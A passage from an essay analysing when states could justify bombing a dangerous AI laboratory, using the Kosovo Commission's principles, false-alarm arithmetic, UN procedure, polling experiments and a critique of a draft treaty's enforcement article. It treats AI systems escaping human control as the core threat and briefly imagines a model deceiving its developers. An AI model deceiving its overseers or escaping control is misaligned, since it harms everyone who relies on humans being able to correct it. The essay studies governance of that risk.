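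A coalition could use all this to show that it had not invented the danger, but not that other governments considered any particular project dangerous enough to bomb. Even the worried governments were asking for standards and inspections, and the country with most of the leading laboratories was refusing to be bound by global rules.

### The cost of waiting for proof

The best argument for acting anyway is that the harm would be global and permanent, whereas most of Kosovo's refugees went home within months. A 10 per cent chance of human extinction would mean an expected loss of some 800 million lives, compared with about 10,000 people killed in Kosovo during the bombing. Scher and colleagues note that governments impose strict rules on the nuclear industry to prevent accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

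Waiting for better evidence also has dangers. The UN panel described a dilemma in which governments need robust evidence to regulate AI well, but the evidence tends to lag behind the technology, as Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. Browne compares this with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some of the physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely, but AI developers have no such calculation to rely on.

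Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Council in September that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)). A laboratory that could not meet this standard would have little right to complain if others told it to stop. Bombing it would be a much larger step. But if the laboratory refused to stop, every peaceful measure had failed and the system was days from completion, it would be hard to argue that one permanent member's veto morally obliged the rest of the world to wait.

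However, this argument can justify attacking almost anything people fear, because even a tiny probability is enough if the feared harm is large enough. Someone who put the risk of extinction at one in a thousand would still expect eight million deaths, more than enough to outweigh the harm of an air raid. In 2008 a few people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Expected deaths alone would have given them a case for bombing it. The same calculation can also count against the coalition, because attacking a nuclear-armed state risks killing hundreds of millions of people.

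This is a good reason to reject the arithmetic as sufficient, but AI differs from the collider. Physicists reviewed the collider and found no danger, whereas the UN's scientists could offer no assurance about AI, and the heads of leading AI companies say their own products might threaten humanity. Requiring serious concern among independent experts would rule out the collider and most other scares, but not research on engineered viruses or the nuclear weapons that nine countries keep. Anyone who accepts the argument for AI has to explain why it doesn't also justify attacks on those. A possible answer is that governments have some experience of containing viruses and deterring nuclear war, but none of containing a superintelligence. That is fair, although Browne, who worked on nuclear policy for years, attributes the absence of nuclear disaster partly to luck.

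### How often would the coalition be wrong?

Even if a truly dangerous project would be sufficient cause, the coalition would still have to identify one. A simple example with invented numbers suggests how difficult that could be.

Suppose there were 10,000 suspect projects, far more than exist, and 5 per cent of them, or 500, were dangerous. If intelligence agencies flagged 90 per cent of the dangerous projects and 10 per cent of the 9,500 harmless ones, they would flag 450 dangerous projects and 950 harmless ones. Only about 32 per cent of the 1,400 flagged projects would be dangerous. If a coalition bombed every flagged project, about two-thirds of its targets would be harmless, even though its agencies had judged 90 per cent of all the projects correctly.

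This happens because harmless projects are so much more common. If *p* is the share of suspect projects that are dangerous, *d* the share of dangerous ones that intelligence flags, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the chance that a flagged project is dangerous is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Assumption | Projects flagged | Dangerous projects among them | Dangerous projects missed |
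|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 1,400 | 450 (32%) | 50 |
| Intelligence flags 99% of dangerous projects | 1,445 | 495 (34%) | 5 |
| Intelligence flags only 1% of harmless projects | 545 | 450 (83%) | 50 |
| Inspectors independently check each flagged project, with the original error rates | 500 | 405 (81%) | 95 |
| Only 1% of suspect projects are dangerous | 1,080 | 90 (8%) | 10 |

Cutting false alarms or adding inspections helps much more than getting better at spotting dangerous projects, which does little because the false alarms remain. Inspections also clear some dangerous projects, so a coalition that most feared missing one might be tempted to skip inspections. The improvement from inspections also depends on their being independent of the original intelligence. If the inspectors rely on the same informant as the intelligence agencies, such as the defector who misled the agencies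 about Iraq, they will probably repeat the same mistake.

The host state might refuse to let inspectors in. Suppose that 90 per cent of the flagged dangerous projects refuse, but so do half of the flagged harmless ones, to protect trade secrets. Then about 46 per cent of the projects that refuse are dangerous, which is still less than half. If inspections were so routine that only 5 per cent of the harmless projects refused, the figure would be about 90 per cent. Governments that want to treat a refusal as strong evidence of danger therefore need to make inspections routine well before a crisis.

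A coalition that feared extinction might decide that 32 per cent was enough. It should say openly that it expects to be wrong more often than right, and it would have to justify acting on those odds to people in the countries it bombed. By contrast, few of NATO's critics in 1999 doubted that Serbian forces were abusing people in Kosovo.

Nobody knows how often intelligence agencies would misjudge an AI project. They can check their record on nuclear programmes against what inspectors later find, but no inspection can yet establish whether an unfinished AI system would have escaped control. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, inspectors could establish whether a project had broken the limit on computing power. But Scher and colleagues also say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities. A coalition could therefore bomb a project that had broken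 the limit but was harmless.

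## Who could act, on whose authority, and how abuse could be limited

A coalition that could easily bomb the wrong laboratory has good reason to let other governments check its decision first. Several of the Kosovo Commission's eight contextual principles (numbers 4 to 11 on its list) concern such checks, and the rest mostly concern how the interveners behave. If a strike has already met the three threshold principles, because the project is dangerous enough and the strike would probably end the danger, what the attackers must do to meet the contextual principles depends mostly on who is protecting the project.

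### Three kinds of target

The table compares three cases. In the first, all five permanent members of the Security Council oppose a project in a small state. In the second, the project belongs to a permanent member. In the third, the project is in a weaker state that a permanent member protects, as Russia protected Yugoslavia in 1999.

| Contextual principle | Small state with no protector | Permanent member | Weaker state with a protector |
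|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Serious attempt at a peaceful solution | The five can offer terms together | Only mutual limits have much chance | The protector has to join the talks |
| 5. A veto blocks the Council | No veto, so no excuse for bypassing the Council | Veto certain | Veto likely |
| 6. Milder measures have failed | A chip embargo could well succeed | Export controls may slow the project without stopping it | An embargo leaks if the protector ignores it |
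| 7. Several states decide and take part | The Council's vote provides this | Many allies would fear retaliation | Possible, and more convincing if the states come from different blocs |
| 8. No censure by a main UN organ | Censure very unlikely | The General Assembly might censure the attack | The General Assembly might censure the attack |
| 9. Stricter obedience to the laws of war | Hard if the site is civilian | Hard if the site is civilian | Hard if the site is civilian |
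| 10. No territorial or economic goals | Doubtful if the five keep similar projects | Doubtful, since the attackers are probably competitors | Depends on who gains from the strike |
| 11. Help with rebuilding | The Council can organize it | The target would probably refuse it | Needs the protector's cooperation, as in 1999 |

The Kosovo argument is unnecessary against a small state that no permanent member protects, because the Security Council can authorize force. The five permanent members would still need votes from four of the ten elected members to reach the required nine. If they fell short, they could not rely on principle 5, which makes no allowance for a proposal that too few members support.

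The other principles would still be useful as rules of conduct, since the Commission meant them for UN operations too. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, the American scholars Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane judge the Council a legitimate institution for deciding on force, but they rate it poorly on openness and note that no court can review its decisions. The five permanent members could lawfully close a small country's laboratory while their own companies continued the same work, and the small country would have nowhere to appeal.

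If the project belongs to a permanent member, the contextual principles are easy to satisfy. That member would certainly use its veto, a few allies might join the attack, and any permanent member in the coalition could block censure by the Council. The principles contain no separate test of whether the attack might start a nuclear war. That risk is covered only by the threshold principle that the chosen method must be able to end the catastrophe, and it is very hard to see how a strike on the United States or China could meet it. Secret sabotage might be less dangerous, but it fails principle 7, because other governments can't share in a decision they don't know about.

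The Kosovo argument is most useful when a permanent member of the Security Council protects a weaker host, because the Council can't act, the host can't destroy its attackers, and a strike might succeed. But a small country trying to build superintelligence would need chips, engineers and probably money from abroad. If most of these came from the protector, the project might in effect be the protector's own, and bombing it could be nearly as dangerous as bombing the protector's territory. Kosovo was different because Russia did not run the Serbian police. The closest match would be a project that the host largely controls and whose protector values the host's friendship more than the laboratory, but such projects may be rare.

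Because a protector that supplies the host's chips can also cut them off, the coalition would have to negotiate with the protector at least as seriously as with the host before it could say that peaceful means were exhausted. A reasonable offer would let the host keep something. Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would let a country keep running its AI chips as long as inspectors could confirm that it was not using them for dangerous work, which gives the country a reason to let inspectors in. NATO's terms at Rambouillet show the risk of demanding much more than the danger requires.

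Obeying the laws of war could be the hardest of the eight principles to meet, whoever owns the project. Attackers may target an object only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. A commercial data centre that trains a new model and stores a hospital's records may not qualify, however dangerous the model is. If the army also used the site, the coalition could cite that use, but that would not be its real reason for the strike. The rule protects civilians in wartime, and its drafters did not foresee a civilian building that might endanger everyone. But the Commission wanted humanitarian interveners to follow stricter rules than other armies, so a coalition that claimed the Commission's approval could hardly ask for looser ones.

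### Substitutes for the Council

If a veto blocked the Security Council, a coalition could seek approval from the General Assembly, a regional organization, a treaty organization or only its own members. None of them could make it lawful to attack an outside state that did not consent. Buchanan and Keohane argue, however, that the Council lacks "unconditional exclusive legitimacy", so another body's approval might have some moral weight even without legal force.

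The General Assembly would be the most impressive substitute for the Security Council. A recommendation would need two-thirds of the votes cast, so 65 votes against would defeat it if every member voted. Abstentions do not count as votes, so if 60 states abstained, 89 votes in favor would be enough, but then fewer than half of the UN's members would have supported the coalition. Under Uniting for Peace, the Assembly could recommend only measures short of force against a system that had not yet done any harm.

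Many governments would have little reason to vote yes. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a UN advisory body's survey which found that the G7 states were party to all of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI, while more than a hundred states were party to none. Chesterman adds that many people in developing countries worry less about the misuse of AI than about missing its benefits. A coalition would be asking governments that had no say in the limits to support bombing those who broke them. A coalition that expects to need their votes should involve them in writing the limits.

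Regional organizations have a natural claim to deal with a crisis that threatens neighbouring countries first, as the war in Liberia did. An uncontrolled AI system would be no more dangerous to neighbouring countries than to distant ones, so neighbours would have no special standing to act. A regional organization's approval would mean more if the country hosting the system were a member and had accepted the organization's power to intervene, as African Union members have.

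Advance consent is also the basis of what Buchanan and Keohane call "precommitment regimes". A state would choose a group of other states and let them intervene, without the Council's authorization, if a well-defined emergency occurred. Buchanan and Keohane had in mind coups against fragile democracies and massive abuses of human rights. A small country with large data centres could make a similar arrangement for AI, naming the governments that could disable a site if a system escaped or an armed group seized it. It could leave out states it distrusted. Such consent would be a better basis for intervention than anything NATO had in 1999, but a government that meant to build superintelligence in defiance of everyone else would be unlikely to sign.

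A coalition of democracies would be easier to assemble. Buchanan and Keohane proposed one in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004) as a fallback for states whose case the Security Council had blocked, but they had become sceptical of the idea by the time they wrote about precommitment. Its particular flaw for AI is that it leaves out China, without which no limit would last long. A coalition that answered only to itself would have the weakest claim to authority of all. NATO's claim in 1999 was a little stronger because all nineteen members had to agree.

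### What approval does to public opinion

A coalition of allies might not need the UN to persuade its own voters. In the main experiment in Chu (2025), *Social Cues*, Americans read an invented news article about armed groups that had killed thousands of civilians in a foreign country. Readers were randomly assigned a version in which NATO and the Security Council both opposed intervention, only NATO supported it, or both supported it. The US government favoured intervening in every version. Because the versions were assigned randomly, any large difference in the readers' answers probably came from the organizations' positions.

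Chu ran similar experiments in other countries and also polled British members of parliament:

| People questioned | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American public, main survey | 1,000 | NATO's support raised approval by 26.4 percentage points; adding the Council's raised it by another 4.3, which could be chance |
| American public, including cases with the Council's support alone | 408 | On average, NATO's support added 15.7 points and the Council's 6 |
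| Japanese public, two surveys combined | 7,852 | NATO's support alone added about 16 points and the Council's alone about 7 |
| British members of parliament (a poll, not an experiment) | 103 | 47% preferred NATO's approval without the Council's; 21% preferred the reverse |
| Egyptian public | 1,839 | Only the Arab League's support made a clear difference, of almost 6 points |

Polls from real crises are consistent with the American results. Chu reports that 53 per cent of Americans supported intervention in Kosovo, which only NATO backed, and 57 per cent supported intervention in Bosnia, which the Council had also approved.

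Chu attributes NATO's effect to people taking their cue from countries they identify with. In the smaller American survey, NATO's support added 22.6 points among people who saw Canada, Germany, France and Britain as friendly, but only 6.9 among people who felt less warmly towards them, though the difference could be due to chance. In another survey, telling people how many lives an intervention would save and what it would cost hardly changed NATO's effect. If Chu is right, approval by allies persuades people mainly by making a war look respectable, and people learn little from it about whether the war is a good idea.

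Busby, Kafura and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment on American foreign policy professionals and the public, and reported in *Multilateralism and the Use of Force* that the professionals responded more strongly to multilateral approval. It also matters which country objects. Matsumura and Tago (2019), in *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, found that British and French vetoes gave Americans useful information about a proposed US military action. People learn little from the veto of a country that always objects. American voters would therefore probably take a British veto of a strike on an AI laboratory much more seriously than a Chinese one, even if the Chinese objection was better.

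These experiments concerned rescuing people who were already being killed. None involved a laboratory that had harmed nobody, or a target protected by a nuclear power, so the percentages can't predict how people would react to an AI strike. They do suggest that leaders would gain little at home by seeking approval beyond their own alliance, but acceptance abroad depends on that approval. In Egypt NATO's endorsement made no clear difference, and in experiments in Brazil and China the UN's approval affected support for force more than whether the target was a democracy did. Chu also cites research in which governments gained support among foreign publics by asking for the Council's approval, even when permanent members then blocked it. NATO didn't ask in 1999, but an AI coalition probably should, even if a veto were certain.

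### Pretexts peculiar to AI

AI makes it easier for a government to hide a selfish motive behind a good cause, because the same data centre can train a dangerous system, a profitable product and military software. A strike would set back all three. Patell and Guest report US government awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of $200 million, for military uses of AI. If the United States bombed a foreign laboratory, these companies would lose a competitor and its armed forces would gain on a rival, whether or not the president intended either result. A Chinese strike would benefit China's companies and armed forces in the same way.

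A government might also want to protect its own lead. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that about three-quarters of the computing power in the large AI clusters it tracked was in the United States and about 15 per cent in China. The shares will have changed since, but a country with anything like that advantage has an interest in stopping the race while it is ahead. It could propose a limit on all new training, which would sound neutral, and keep using the superior systems it had already trained. The country that was behind, unable to catch up, would be tempted to call the leader's project uncontrollable. The danger could still be real, but the two governments best able to detect a dangerous project are also the two with most to gain from exaggerating one.

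Secret evidence would make it harder to tell whether the claimed danger was real. Intelligence agencies already protect their sources, but a full account of why an AI system was dangerous might also help someone else build one, so even an honest government would have reason to withhold it. When Colin Powell described Iraq's supposed mobile laboratories to the Security Council in 2003, inspectors could at least look for them afterwards. A claim that an unfinished model had begun to deceive its developers would be harder to check, particularly after bombs had destroyed the computers that held the model.

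The best available sign of a coalition's motives is how it treats similar AI projects in allied countries. If it advised an allied laboratory but gave a rival's laboratory an ultimatum on much the same evidence, other governments would be right to suspect that safety was not its main reason for acting.

### Bombing what one is also building

A coalition is harder to defend when its own companies are doing the same work as the target. Its defenders could point out that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council keep their nuclear weapons while trying to stop other countries from getting any. Many governments resent this, but most have accepted it in the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Defenders could also say, correctly, that the coalition's hypocrisy would not make its accusation false or a reckless laboratory any safer.

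The nuclear comparison fails if the coalition fears loss of control. Governments worry about who owns a nuclear weapon because the owner decides whether to use it. But if nobody could control a superintelligence, one from California would be as dangerous as one from North Korea. A coalition that destroyed the North Korean project and continued with the Californian one would not have ended the danger, so it would fail the third threshold principle. It would also look hypocritical, and might be showing that it did not believe its own warning.

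Buchanan and Keohane hold that a gross disparity between an institution's conduct and its proclaimed goals puts its legitimacy in serious doubt. A coalition that existed to prevent superintelligence while building it would be about as clear an example as one could find.

A coalition that fears loss of control over AI can't legitimately use force against others unless it has stopped the same work at home. The one defensible exception would be a coalition that had a way to control its own system that the target lacked. Outside experts would have to confirm this, and the UN's scientific panel found in 2026 that nobody could guarantee that AI agents would obey their instructions. Until somebody can, no coalition qualifies for the exception. If the coalition really fears a rival's dominance, stopping at home might seem foolish to it, but then it should not describe its use of force as a rescue.

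A promise to stop would not be enough, since the coalition could break it. Patell and Guest distinguish promises that would be damaging to break from what they call "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would leave a country barely able to do the forbidden thing. They were writing about reassuring rivals, but the distinction also applies to a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's large chip clusters that would let either government permanently shut down the other's clusters. Neither military would like this, but it would be much more convincing than a promise.

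### Safeguards, and how Article XII measures up

Buchanan and Keohane designed their 2004 scheme to limit the abuse of preventive force, and much of it could apply to AI. States that wanted to attack would have to show the Security Council their evidence beforehand and agree to let an impartial body judge them afterwards. They would face penalties if that body found that they had made false statements or used excessive force. States that had opposed an attack would also face penalties if the body later found it justified. Banta (2018) criticizes such schemes but considers this one among the most sophisticated.

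They also considered how a powerful state might cheat. It could promise compensation and then refuse to pay, so they suggested that it deposit assets in advance, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. It could also veto the review. To prevent this, the Council might agree beforehand to treat votes on the reviewers and their report as procedural, which would remove the veto. Permanent members would have to accept that change before they knew whose war the reviewers would examine. It is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so even before a crisis, and neither would agree once one had begun.

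A deposit would also reveal something about a coalition's motives. A coalition that feared extinction would willingly put up the price of the data centre it meant to destroy, whereas one that wanted to hurt a competitor would lose part of its gain. Patell and Guest's work suggests a limit to this test, because a government that expected AI to make it dominant might think almost any payment worthwhile. Whether the government stopped its own AI project would be a better test, because stopping would remove its chance of dominance.

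Reviewers could check how many chips the laboratory had, how large its training run was, whether it had hidden earlier failures, and whether the coalition had described its evidence honestly, but not whether a destroyed AI system would have escaped. Criteria for using force should therefore refer to facts that reviewers can check. Publishing the criteria in advance might also restrain governments. Buchanan and Keohane note that states at the World Trade Organization hesitate to use legal arguments that others could later turn against them, and an American government would likewise hesitate to endorse a test that its own laboratories failed.

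Article XII of Scher and colleagues' agreement does well on published criteria, because a laboratory can tell from its numerical limits when it is breaking the rules. But the Executive Council, which would at first include only the United States and China, could amend those rules by consensus, while everyone else could only recommend changes. The two governments could raise a limit that constrained their own companies and then help to bomb a country that exceeded the new one.

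The agreement's best feature is that the halt would bind the United States and China as well as everyone else. The researchers accept that the United States would give up its lead. This removes much of the suspicion about rivals and pretexts, but not all of it, because the agreement allows different methods of checking different sites. The researchers would permit less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres, since they expect that armies and intelligence agencies may not want anyone monitoring them. They admit that other members might find this unfair, and those members would have reason to, because they would fear a secret military project more than any other kind.

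The provisions on evidence are much weaker. A member may attack on "credible evidence", but the article does not say who has to find it credible. The agreement would set up a technical body to track chips and collect reports, and would oblige members to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. These measures could produce good independent evidence, but a member could attack without a finding from the technical body, and its public statement would not have to include any evidence. The Executive Council has to approve a surprise inspection but not an attack, so bombing a suspected site would be procedurally easier than inspecting it. Unless a system is about to escape, the host should first have the chance to admit inspectors, and an attack should follow only if the host refuses or the inspectors confirm the danger.

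The text limits the aims of force more strictly than anything NATO accepted in 1999. But its list of forbidden pretexts leaves out commercial or technological advantage, the most likely ulterior motive in a dispute about AI. One added sentence could close that gap, for instance by barring the attacker's companies for some years from hiring the target's engineers or taking over its customers.

The article lets the attacker decide when the threat has passed, as does the version that If Anyone Builds It published. This clause is probably less dangerous than it looks, because any one of the article's stopping conditions is enough to end an attack. The attacker's decision can therefore end an attack early but can't prolong one after the coalition has certified that the forbidden work has stopped. But the article sets no deadline for certification, and if certification needed the attacker's agreement,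 the attacker could keep bombing for as long as it withheld that agreement. An open-ended mandate, like the one the Council gave its Kosovo mission in 1999, is far better suited to peacekeeping than to bombing. A better rule would let the permission to use force expire after a few days unless governments that were not taking part renewed it.

Nothing in Article XII stops an attacker from taking part when the Executive Council reviews its attack. At first, the only reviewers of an American strike would be the American government and its main rival. They might deadlock, or each might excuse the other's strikes in return for the same favour. Scientists and lawyers from countries outside both blocs would be more credible reviewers, if the members chose them before any crisis and gave them access to the site and the intelligence. Independent reviewers matter most in an emergency, when Article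 XII lets a member skip sanctions and diplomacy. The review is then the only check on an attacker that says it had only hours to act.
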